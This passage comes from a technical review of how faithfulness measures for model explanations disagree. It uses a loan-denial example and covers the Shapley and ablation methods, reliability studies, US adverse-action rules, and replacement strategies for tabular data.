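The interaction between utilisation and credit history causes the reversal. Removing either feature eliminates their whole joint effect of 4, so a notice that names just one of them gets full credit for that effect under comprehensiveness. Under sufficiency, a notice must name both to get any credit for it. Without interactions, the two falls would always add up to the same total, so the pair with the highest comprehensiveness would also have the lowest sufficiency.

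Infidelity can give conflicting results for the same attributions, because the evaluator chooses how to change the input. The next table gives the infidelity of three attributions when the evaluator removes one feature at a time, two at a time (averaged over all pairs), or all four together.

| Features removed together | Shapley values | LIME-style fit, σ = 1 | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
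| One | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Two | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Four | 0 | 3.4 | 16 |

Each method ranks first in one row. Shapley values pass the test in the bottom row by construction, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists that test as a separate measure of faithfulness.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their proof uses one model with four yes/no features and three attributions, and each measure ranks a different attribution first. The model's score never falls when a feature is added, so the reversals do not depend on the model behaving erratically.

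An evaluator might try to resolve the disagreement by combining measures. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which presents an attribution method for images, similarly combines two measures by subtracting the area under a deletion curve from the area under an insertion curve. The insertion curve tracks the model's score as features are restored in order of importance, and the deletion curve tracks it as they are removed. The method optimises these areas, so its high combined scores partly result from its design.

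For the loan notices, the equivalent is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, which gives 0.5 for {U, D} and 1.5 for {D, Q}. When no interaction involves more than two features, this difference always ranks notices of the same length by the sum of their Shapley values, so it is not a neutral compromise. An evaluator who uses it has decided, perhaps without noticing, that features should share joint effects equally.

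### Comparisons, assessments and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues offer a framework for finding where two measures part ways. They describe a measure by three choices:

faithfulness of e = A over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω; s)

Here e is the explanation. The distribution ν determines the comparisons ω, the changed inputs that the evaluator compares with the original. The rule ℓ scores the model's response to each comparison, and the rule A combines the scores into one number, usually by averaging. For infidelity, the comparisons are randomly changed inputs, each score is the negative squared error, and A is the mean.

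They rewrote eight published measures in this form and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | What counts as faithful | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attributions predict or track the changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the named features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), PGI |
| Retained support and invariance | The named features alone support a high score, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, area under the insertion curve, PGU |

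Faithfulness correlation replaces random, equal-sized sets of features and correlates the drop in the model's score for each set with the sum of that set's attributions. With one feature per set, it becomes the single-feature test. AOPC perturbs features in order of importance and averages the drops in score. It measures each drop in the same way as comprehensiveness and differs only in covering several set sizes.

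Several conditions keep the three choices separate. The evaluator may not make extra queries to the model to choose comparisons. The assessment may use only the model's scores for the original and the changed input. The explanation must affect the comparisons or the assessment, since otherwise every explanation would get the same score. A rewritten measure must also rank all explanations of an input in the same order as the original measure.

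The framework covers attributions and selected features for single predictions by a fixed model. It leaves out tests that retrain the model after removing features. Shanklin and colleagues think a similar analysis may work for counterfactuals but do not attempt one.

With the framework, the bank can replace a choice between named measures with more concrete questions. Should a notice identify the features whose removal would lower the score most, or the features that account for most of the score by themselves? Should it matter whether a change raises or lowers the score? The framework doesn't supply the answers, but without them an evaluator has no basis for choosing between the measures.

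### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general requirement of faithfulness is incompletely specified. An explanation's claim about the model must be accurate, but the requirement doesn't determine what the claim is. A denial notice that lists delinquency and inquiries could mean that the denial depended on them, or that they were enough to support it. The two readings require different tests. The notice doesn't indicate which reading is right, so the evaluator has to decide based on the explanation's purpose.

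They contrast this view with two others. One is that the measures are imperfect readings of a single quantity, like two faulty thermometers giving different readings of the same temperature. If so, better measurement should bring the readings closer together. The loan example is strong evidence against this as a general account, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the notices in opposite orders even though the formula is known and the calculations contain no sampling or estimation error.

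Some disagreement comes from measurement error, such as using too few random changes to estimate an average. Disagreement over the reference value is harder to classify, because that value may be part of what the evaluator wants to know or merely a way to simulate a missing feature. Shanklin and colleagues accept that its role depends on the setting and method.

The other view is that the measures reflect competing concepts of faithfulness. For example, *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's internal state. Two neural networks could return the same score for every applicant but compute it differently. All eight measures in the framework would rate an explanation as equally faithful to both networks, even though it might describe the internal state of only one.

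Shanklin and colleagues reply that all the measures they rewrote judge accuracy against the model's outputs. That is true, but their conditions allow only measures that use outputs, so the comparison could not have included one based on internal computation. Their argument shows that we can explain why these eight measures disagree without assuming rival concepts of faithfulness. It does not show that researchers agree on what faithfulness is, and they limit their conclusion accordingly.

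In practice the two concepts can be hard to separate. Pinto and Paquette propose a questionnaire about a neural network that detects students who game a learning system. Participants see the patterns the network has learned and predict whether it would flag a given sequence of actions, which tests only the output. They also identify the pattern that matches the sequence, which concerns the network's workings. A developer who plans to edit a network needs evidence about its workings. Tests of the outputs are usually enough for an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision.

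### Testing the measures themselves

Separate studies test the measures themselves, some for reliability (whether a measure gives consistent results) and others for validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). Testing validity requires explanations whose quality is already known.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used reliability statistics from psychological testing. They trained a neural network to sort small photographs into ten classes and used four attribution methods to explain its outputs for 10,000 test images. As a baseline, they added edge detection, which outlines shapes without using the network. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if a measure ranks the methods in the same order for every image and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.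 The highest value was 0.48, for AOPC, and the single-feature correlation test reached at most 0.18.

A low alpha is inconclusive, because one attribution method may really be better for images of frogs and another for images of trucks. But it does mean that a method's average score doesn't reliably predict how well it will explain the next image. An evaluator who needs to vouch for individual explanations, as a bank does, should look at the spread of scores as well as the mean.

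The order of removal also affected the ranking of the methods, which reversed when Tomsett and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first instead of the most relevant. Edge detection then did well, although it contains no information about the network. This is partly because it assigns low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those with an average colour removes little information that the network uses. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset, and they present the study only as proof that measures can be unreliable.

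*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a software tool that tests a measure's reliability by adding noise to the input or the model. If the noise is too weak to change the predicted class, the measure's scores and rankings should stay much the same. If the noise is strong enough to change the class, the scores should drop. MetaQuantus averages four such checks into a score from 0 to 1.

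On the ImageNet photo dataset, faithfulness correlation scored 0.480 and pixel-flipping, which removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the model's output, scored 0.698. Under weak noise, pixel-flipping gave a method the same rank as before about 71% of the time. Faithfulness correlation did so only about a third of the time, which is as often as random ranking would have, since the test compared three methods.

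These figures support a choice between two measures on photographs, but Hedström and colleagues had not yet tested tables or text. They also point out that a reliable measure is not necessarily valid. For example, a measure of how evenly an explanation spreads importance over the pixels kept its rankings perfectly under weak noise, even though it has nothing to do with faithfulness.

### Measures tested on known explanations

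Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to test the validity of fidelity measures directly. They trained decision trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses and took each explanation from the path that the image followed through the tree. They considered these explanations perfect, so any measure that gave them less than a perfect score had to be wrong.

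| Measure | Perfect score | Plain background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Single-feature correlation | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (AOPC) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

The plain-background results do not justify Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' strong conclusion that none of the four measures is reliable enough for real use. The explanations weight each pixel by how much it helped to separate the training images, which may differ from how much the output falls when that pixel is removed. A correlation below 1 may reflect this difference, just as exact Shapley values score −0.75 on the loan model. AOPC is an average fall in the output, so its best possible value depends on how far the output can fall and need not be 1.

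The change between backgrounds is better evidence. The same procedure produced the explanations for both backgrounds, but faithfulness correlation fell by more than half, probably because black patches on a textured image create inputs unlike the training data.

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared three measures on five tabular datasets, including German credit data. The first was PGI. The second was the area under an ablation curve, which tracks the model's accuracy over a whole dataset as the evaluator disturbs features in order of importance. The third, bottleneck distance, compares the overall shape of one method's set of explanations with the shapes of the sets that other methods produce.

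In their most informative experiment, they started with correct explanations of a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them between cases. A valid measure's score should worsen steadily as more explanations are shuffled, but only the ablation curve's did. Bottleneck distance barely changed until more than half of the explanations were matched to the wrong case, and PGI did not fall steadily.

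PGI also depended on its settings. For one attribution method applied to a neural network on a dataset of spam emails, the best reference was cases from the opposite class when k was 11 or less, a sample of the training data when k was 12 to 41, and the median of each feature when k was higher. With one type of noise, random numbers scored higher than the explanations that used the median.

The loan model shows how the noise level alone can change a ranking. For yes/no features, Barr and colleagues flip each value with 30% probability. At that rate, PGU for the log-odds is 1.95 for {U, D} and 2.04 for {D, Q}, so {U, D} is better. If every value flips, PGU equals sufficiency and {D, Q} is better. The order changes at a flip rate of 37.5%. Light noise rarely flips utilisation and credit history together, so PGU counts their joint effect almost twice.

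Barr and colleagues found little consensus among the three measures overall, but PGI and the ablation curve ranked the same three explanations highest, in the same order, on all five datasets. Bottleneck distance produced different top rankings. However, it gives better scores to explanations that resemble the others, so a bad explanation would score well if most of the others were also bad. Much of the disagreement about the best explanations therefore comes from bottleneck distance, which has only a weak claim to measure faithfulness.

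A bank can repeat the shuffling experiment on its own model by swapping notices between applicants. The explanations must contain information about the individual applicant, but they do not need to be correct. If a measure gives the same score after the swap, either the notices are nearly all alike or the measure is not testing what they state about each person.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) gives a more general version of this idea, called diagnosticity. It is the probability that a measure F ranks explanation u above explanation v, given that u really is more faithful:

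D(F) = P( u ≻F v | u ≻ v )

Pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful are hard to find. A random explanation can serve as the less faithful one, but a measure that passes this easy test may still be unable to tell which of two serious candidates is more faithful.

### More recent comparisons

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, SHAP and feature ablation across 32 datasets and three model types, grouping the results by how well the models predicted. For cases that all the models got right, average scores on the single-feature correlation test ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 for ablation, from 0.28 to 0.57 for SHAP, and from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME.

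We would expect this pattern from the loan example. Ablation calculates its attributions by almost the same operation as the test, and Pereira and colleagues suggest that this is why it scores highly. They also used selectivity, which removes features cumulatively in order of importance, and on this measure the three methods scored almost the same. In one typical group, the averages were 0.495 for LIME, 0.500 for SHAP and 0.488 for ablation, where lower is better.

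They consider selectivity the fairer way to compare ablation with the other two. Selectivity does remove ablation's built-in advantage, but the near-identical scores are hard to interpret, because the methods may be equally faithful or the measure may be too blunt to tell them apart. Adding random rankings to the comparison would help show which is true, because a measure that can't distinguish LIME from a random ranking is too blunt.

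Faithfulness measures also disagree about explanations in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness to language models' explanations of their answers to commonsense questions. Averaged over four older models, the tests disagreed on 48% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) responds to such doubts by advising evaluators not to use faithfulness as their only criterion. That is sensible, but a bank that adds tests of stability and brevity still has to decide what makes a notice faithful. Reliability studies can help the bank discard measures that change with trivial details, but they can't help it choose between comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the loan model, where both are exact.

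### What US law requires of a credit-denial notice

Shanklin and colleagues use the US adverse action notice to show how a setting can narrow the choice of faithfulness measure. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to state the principal reasons for a denial. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, those reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason.

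In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that this duty applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. In April 2026 it published a rule that removed Regulation B's effects test, which concerned lending practices that disadvantage a protected group even without treating its members differently. According to Shanklin and colleagues, neither the withdrawal nor the rule changed the notice requirements, the official interpretation they rely on or the ban on treating protected groups differently.

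The law therefore requires a form of faithfulness but no particular measure of it. The official interpretation gives two examples of how to select reasons and allows other methods. In one example, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the passing score. The other uses the average of all applicants.

The notices have two purposes that matter when choosing a measure. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, which works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. The notices are also meant to help applicants improve their record or correct an error.

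### The Wells Fargo procedure as a faithfulness measure

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a Shapley procedure that first groups related features into factors, each of which a notice can express as one reason. For example, several measures of past borrowing might form a single factor. The notice then lists the factors with the largest Shapley values. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure.

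Shanklin and colleagues show that this selection is equivalent to maximising a variant of faithfulness correlation. The evaluator draws random groups of factors and replaces each group with the reference values. The score is the correlation between the fall in s and the share of the notice's reasons that the group contains. A group D of |D| factors, out of m in total, has a probability proportional to

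1 / [ C(m, |D|) × |D| × (m − |D|) ]

where C(m, |D|) is the number of groups of that size. With the four features of the loan model as factors, each group of one or three is twice as likely as each group of two. The table shows that the correlation ranks notices in the same order as their average Shapley value.

| Notice | Average Shapley value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| D and Q | 2.75 | 0.69 |
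| U and D | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| U and H | 2 | 0.43 |

The equivalence shows that a lender has to defend the choice of reference applicant and the way the weights treat interacting factors, but it does not justify the procedure.

### Choosing the reference applicant

The reference is the easier of the two to settle. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the approval threshold, and both the rules and the purposes of the notice support that choice. One of the official examples uses applicants who only just passed, and a comparison with an ideal customer does little to show an applicant where the application fell short. The illustration by Nair and colleagues instead uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

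In the loan model, this choice changes every reason in the notice. Three approved profiles are tied for closest to the threshold, each scoring −0.5. All three include the delinquency and the inquiries, so these features have Shapley values of 0 when the applicant is compared with any of them. Each profile lacks utilisation, credit history or both, and these two features receive 2 each when averaged over the three profiles. The notice would then name utilisation and credit history, rather than the delinquency and the inquiries it names with the spotless reference applicant.

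Averaging is important here because a notice based only on the profile that differs in utilisation would give utilisation all the weight and omit credit history, while one based only on the profile that differs in credit history would do the opposite. More than one applicant can be "near the threshold", so a bank should check whether equally good references give the same reasons.

### Dividing or counting joint effects

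Even with the spotless reference, the evaluator must still choose how to treat interactions. Shapley values split the joint effect of utilisation and credit history, so the notice lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting utilisation alone would reverse the decision, while correcting either of the listed problems alone would not. A notice meant to help applicants find errors and improve their record can therefore direct them away from the most useful change.

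There is also a good case for dividing joint effects. If "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the difference, ablation overstates utilisation and credit history by counting their joint effect twice. Division also handles penalties better when either of two factors can trigger them, since ablation misses such penalties if both factors are present. Suppose the model, instead of the interaction, added 8 to the score if utilisation was high or the credit history was short. A notice based on ablation would omit this penalty, the largest in the model, but Shapley values would give the two factors 4 each, more than the delinquency and the inquiries.

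The rules do not resolve this disagreement. A lender does not have to quantify the reasons in a notice, so the notice does not commit it to dividing responsibility among them, but the rules do not forbid selecting reasons by their share of responsibility. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking must still explain how it helps applicants who want to correct or improve their record.

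Treating the interacting features as a single factor can reduce the conflict. If utilisation and credit history form one factor, it has a Shapley value of 4 and an ablation effect of 4, compared with 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries. A notice that names the joint factor and the delinquency has a comprehensiveness of 7 and a sufficiency of 2.5. It does better on both measures than the notice that names the delinquency and the inquiries, which has 5.5 and 4. The procedure of Nair and colleagues already groups features, but by what they describe rather than by how they interact. The bank would first have to find the important interactions, then word the joint reason so that the applicant understands that improving either part would help. A regulator might not accept such a reason as specific enough.

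Commercial tools require similar care. Upstart, Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI have described ways to generate reasons for notices, but Shanklin and colleagues found less detail about how these work than about the Wells Fargo procedure. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, published tests of credit explanation tools in 2023 with the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. The tests used different criteria to assess the reasons a tool discloses. A lender who relies on such results should find out what scored well on each criterion, and especially whether the test changed factors separately or together, because this can determine which tool looks more faithful on a model with interactions.

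## Adapting the tests to tabular data and to the model

An evaluator who removes a feature to test faithfulness needs a value to replace it with. The loan model makes this easy because 0 always means that the problem is absent, but real lending data has few columns like that.

Velmurugan and colleagues point out that developers designed most explanation methods for images and text and adapted them to tables later. An evaluator can hide part of a photograph by blurring it into its surroundings, or delete a word from a sentence. The order of columns in a table is arbitrary, so a column has no surroundings to blur into. Columns also differ in type and scale. Random noise between −1 and 1 barely changes an income in pounds but can turn a yes into a no in a yes/no column. Replacing a value with zero isn't neutral either, because in a column for the months since the last delinquency, zero means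 that the applicant has just missed a payment.

### Rows that no applicant could have

Suppose the bank also records each applicant's housing and the date of their last delinquency. Many models accept only numbers, so the bank uses one-hot encoding, which turns housing into three columns, one per category, and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. The table shows what happens to a renter's data when a test changes some of the columns.

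| Row | Rents | Owns | Has a mortgage | Past delinquency | Months since last delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original applicant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Housing columns set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Housing columns set to their averages | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 5 |
| Housing columns sampled separately | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Delinquency set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

None of the altered rows describes a possible applicant. The model still scores them, but its training data had no similar rows from which to learn the right scores. The last row may also still contain information about delinquencies. If the model detects them from the months column, setting the other column to 0 leaves the score unchanged, and the test counts a correct explanation as wrong.

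*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns that changing one-hot columns independently can switch on several categories at once. It recommends treating the encoding as part of the model, so that the explanation method changes the original column, such as housing, and the encoding step always produces a valid row.

In *BASED-XAI* (2022), Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues at the US bank Capital One studied removal tests on tabular data, including a German credit dataset whose 13 categorical features become 54 columns after encoding. They replaced a category only with another valid category, and ranked each categorical feature by the sum of its columns' attributions. When they treated the columns separately, the accuracy curves were noisier and most columns had very little importance.

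Adding up the attributions is convenient but not always correct. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a common misconception that the sum gives a category's Shapley value. Suppose a model adds 6 to the score when the "rents" column is 1, the "owns" column is 0 and there is a past delinquency. We explain the score of a renter with a delinquency, using an owner without one as the reference. All three columns must switch before the score changes, so each receives a Shapley value of 2, and the two housing columns add up to 4. If housing is a single feature, it shares the effect equally with the delinquency and receives 3. The sum makes housing look more important only because it is stored in two columns.

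The paper recommends the Owen value, which divides the total among whole features and then each feature's share among its columns. *groupShapley* (2021) takes the simpler approach of giving each group of columns one undivided value. Adding up the columns' separate values gives the same answer as these methods unless a joint effect involves several columns of one feature together with another feature. A bank can therefore use the sum for a linear model, but should group the columns for a model that may contain such effects.

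Numerical features can also be represented in more than one way. A bank, for example, may store age as a number or sort it into bands. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) examines how this choice affects SHAP explanations of tabular models. Two evaluations of the same method on the same data may therefore disagree because one used bands, so evaluators should report how they represented each feature.

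### What to put in place of a removed feature

| Replacement | What it presupposes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero means that the feature is absent | Zero months since the last delinquency |
| Mean or median | A typical value tells the model nothing | An applicant who is already typical shows no effect |
| Random value from the same column | Features are independent, or behaviour on unrealistic rows matters | A date of delinquency without a delinquency |
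| Random value that fits the applicant's other features | The evaluator can model how features depend on each other | No effect for a feature that duplicates another |
| Whole group of columns at once | The evaluator knows which columns belong together | No evidence about which column in the group mattered |

The hardest choice is whether the new value should fit the applicant's other features. Suppose again that the bank's applicants have a short credit history exactly when they have many recent inquiries. If the evaluator removes the inquiries and samples a value that fits the short history, the sample is always "many inquiries", so the score doesn't change, even though the model adds 2.5 for this feature. Setting the inquiries to 0 lowers the score by 2.5 but creates an applicant unlike anyone in the data.

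Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Setting the feature to 0 shows how the model's formula uses the inquiries, while sampling a fitting value shows how much the prediction depends on information that only the inquiries provide.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates the weaknesses of each approach. Its experiments used models built to agree on all realistic inputs and differ only on unrealistic ones. Shapley values based on independent replacement changed with the models' behaviour on the unrealistic inputs. Values based on fitting replacements gave correlated features similar attributions, which could also mislead. The paper's own version, which ignores unrealistic inputs, was not affected by these differences and stayed closer to the correct values overall.

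A US denial notice must name factors that the lender actually considered, so a bank has good reason to avoid replacement values chosen to fit the rest of the row, which can attribute influence to a feature that the model ignores. The bank can prevent most impossible rows by changing dependent columns together. Removing the short history and the inquiries at the same time lowers the loan applicant's score by 6.5 and produces an applicant who could exist, but the test no longer separates the effects of the two features.

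An evaluator who wants replacement values that fit the remaining features has to estimate them. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) describes several ways. The evaluator can draw values from similar rows in the data, assume a standard distribution such as the Gaussian, or train a generative model. The evaluator can also skip the sampling and train a regression model to predict the average output from the remaining features.

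These approaches were compared on simulated data with eight features, for which the correct Shapley values could be calculated. Methods that assumed a Gaussian or similar distribution did best on Gaussian data but notably worse on data from another distribution. Regression with TabPFN, a neural network for tables, was the best or nearly the best in most comparisons. Any error in these estimates also affects the faithfulness score, and on real data the evaluator cannot measure that error directly.

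### How the replacement affects the ranking of methods

A deletion test removes features in order of importance and tracks the model's output. How the test replaces the removed features can decide which explanation method scores best, as Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. Replacing features with zero favours methods that account for both the coefficient and the feature's value, such as Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference point to the input. Adding uniform noise favours saliency, which uses only the gradient at the input.

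For example, suppose a score adds 1 for each late payment and 3 for each default, and an applicant has five late payments and one default. Setting late payments to zero lowers the score by 5, while setting defaults to zero lowers it by 3, so late payments matter more under this test. If we instead add random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, the score shifts by an average of 0.5 for late payments and 1.5 for defaults, so defaults matter more. The noise is the same size for both features, so the noise test measures only the coefficients.

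Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. The deletion test's ranking of the methods varied widely with the replacement used for deleted pixels. An insertion test, which starts from an empty image and adds the important pixels first, gave a more stable ranking. But 80% of its score came from images that looked very unlike the training data, so a stable ranking is not enough to justify a replacement.

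The experiments by Hameed and colleagues are more directly relevant to tabular data. They compared three ways of replacing a value on one synthetic and four public datasets: using the median, a random value from the same column, or the value furthest from the original. They also added three checks that a bank could copy.

- **A floor for accuracy.** Train a model on shuffled labels, so that it can learn nothing useful. If a removal test pushes the real model below this model's performance, the replacement has probably done more than remove information.
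- **Random columns.** Add columns of random numbers before training. If an explanation ranks a real feature below them, the feature is probably unimportant, and its place in the ranking deserves little attention.
- **Random order.** Remove the features in random order as well. A useful explanation should make performance fall faster than this.

The furthest value did worst, with performance falling below the floor by an area about three times as large as with the other two replacements. In the loan model, the furthest value turns every 0 into a 1, so "removing" the features of an applicant with none of the four problems produces an applicant with all four. This replacement causes the steep fall in accuracy that follows, which can be mistaken for evidence of a good explanation.

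Hameed and colleagues also distinguish the replacement value used in the test from the reference value used by the explanation method. If an evaluator uses the same value for both, an explanation may score well because the values match rather than because the explanation is good. For explanations of single cases, references from the opposite class gave the largest improvement over random order, at 0.229, compared with 0.081 for the median and 0.037 for the nearest neighbours. This result partly reflects the test, which measures how well the model still separates the classes, so it does not show that opposite-class references suit every explanation.

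### Retraining and masked training

Realistic replacements reduce the number of strange inputs. Another approach is to train the model on incomplete inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. In every training and test case, the evaluator replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest, then trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. A better explanation should lead to a larger drop in accuracy.

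Their results show that unfamiliar inputs can cause much of the accuracy loss in an ordinary removal test. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. When they retrained it on images with the same share of pixels replaced, its accuracy was 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

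Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the explanations. This difference matters in their own demonstration, which used generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the other 12 as most important. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12 without retraining, but when they retrained the model, accuracy held until they reached the informative features. They concluded that ROAR had correctly identified the ranking as bad.

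However, all 16 features in this example contain the same source of noise. A linear model fitted to the data gives weight to the 12 uninformative features because it can use them to subtract that noise from the other four. The original model did rely on those 12 features, so the fall in accuracy without retraining was genuine evidence about that model. ROAR shows which features the task requires, and a given model may use others.

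Duplicate features cause the same difficulty. If a short history and many inquiries always occur together, a retrained model can use one in place of the other, and accuracy falls only when both are removed. Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend testing several levels of removal. They also warn about models that select features during training. The retrained model may start using a feature that the original model ignored, so the evaluator should remove any such features first.

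The pattern of removal can also reveal the class. Suppose an explanation ranks inquiries first for denied applicants and income first for approved ones. After the replacement, denied applicants all have the average number of inquiries and approved ones all have the average income. A new model can learn to recognise the denials from which column contains the average. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the accuracy a retrained model can reach depends on how much the altered data still reveal about the class. A good explanation can therefore score badly if its pattern of removal reveals the class.

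*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this leak by choosing the removals at random during training. It trains a copy of the model a little further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a set share. The test then removes a random selection of the parts that the explanation ranks highest, never exceeding that share. For the loan model, a limit of one half would mean removing at most two of the four features. The same copy can be used to test every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new models for each.

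F-Fidelity was tested by adding growing amounts of noise to a good explanation, so that the correct ranking was known. A valid test that removes the most important parts first should have a correlation of −1 with the noise-based ranking. For the explanation method GradCAM on one image dataset, an ordinary removal test scored 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so both rated the noisier explanations as better. F-Fidelity scored −0.60 on that dataset and −1 on a second image dataset. The experiments covered only images, text and time series, so a bank would have to repeat the noise test on its own tabular data before relying on F-Fidelity.

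| Remedy | Does the test use the deployed model? | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic replacements | Yes | Errors in modelling how features depend on each other |
| ROAR | No, it trains new models for each explanation method | Leaks and duplicate features |
| F-Fidelity | No, it uses a further-trained copy | The copy may rely on different features |
| Training on incomplete rows before deployment | Yes | The bank has to plan for it and may lose accuracy |

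A bank that uses F-Fidelity should at least check that the copy and the deployed model give the same scores to complete applications, although matching scores would not prove that the two models use the same features.

### Time series

Neighbouring values in a time series depend on each other. If an account balance has been stable for a year, replacing one month with the dataset average creates a sudden jump, while the other eleven months still show what the balance was. *groupShapley* suggests dividing the series into chunks and attributing the output to those. An evaluator can likewise remove whole chunks, but the result then depends on where they begin and end.

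Zheng and colleagues tested their procedure, F-Fidelity, on two sets of sensor recordings. On 534 recordings of human activity, F-Fidelity, ROAR and an ordinary removal test all recovered the correct ranking when the results for different amounts of removal were combined. On 400 recordings from a boiler, with the least important parts removed first, the correlation with the correct ranking was 0.22 for the ordinary test, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.86 for F-Fidelity, where 1 is perfect. A test that works on one kind of time series can therefore have a weakness that appears only on another.

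### A benchmark on 32 tables

The benchmark by Pereira and colleagues shows how these choices affect a large comparison. It applied five metrics to LIME, SHAP and feature ablation: two of faithfulness, two of sensitivity to small changes in the input, and one of complexity. The models were logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, so the results may not carry over to neural networks.

Ablation has a built-in advantage on the single-feature correlation test, and its best average for a dataset was at least 0.96 in every performance group. On selectivity, the three methods' averages within a group never differed by more than about 0.04, but across groups the averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.64. The selectivity score therefore depended much more on the dataset and the model than on the explanation method.

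Selectivity also came from image analysis. The software was written for images, so Pereira and colleagues reshaped each row and treated every feature as a pixel. The reshaping is harmless if the test replaces one column at a time, because the arrangement of the columns then doesn't matter. But treating features as pixels ignores their types. Pereira and colleagues one-hot encoded the categorical features and describe no step that ensures the columns from one feature are changed together, so some of the altered rows probably contained impossible combinations of values.

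Complexity had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of features. To calculate it, Pereira and colleagues convert the attributions into shares pᵢ of the total and take their entropy:

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The score ranges from 0, when one feature has all the importance, to the natural logarithm of the number of features. In the benchmark, this maximum ranged from 1.39 for a dataset with four features to 7.48 for one with 1,776. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the formula itself. Dividing each score by its maximum possible value would make comparisons between datasets fairer.

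The settings may explain some of the remaining difference in complexity. LIME and SHAP each fitted a linear model to 200 variations of the input, which is far too few to estimate 1,776 separate effects. The resulting errors are likely to spread small amounts of importance over many features and raise the complexity score. Ablation measures each effect directly, and its explanations had lower average complexity in every group.

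The sample of explanations was also small. For each class, Pereira and colleagues took up to five rows that all the models predicted correctly and up to five that all of them predicted wrongly, so a dataset with two classes gives at most 20 rows. The benchmark covers many kinds of table but provides little evidence about how a method would perform across one bank's applicants.

### What each type of model allows

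Some tests need only the model's outputs, while others need access to its workings or the ability to train it again.

| Requirement | Typical use | Linear model | Tree ensemble | Neural network | Foundation model for tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Removal tests, precision of rules, necessity and sufficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but best in batches |
| Transparency | Comparison with the model's own workings | Yes | Only for a single small tree | No | No |
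| Gradients | Saliency and Integrated Gradients | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parameters to randomise | Parameter randomisation | Yes, but with little to learn | No direct equivalent | Yes | Yes, but it tests the wrong thing |
| Retraining | ROAR, removal of a column | Cheap | Usually affordable | Expensive | A new pass over the data |

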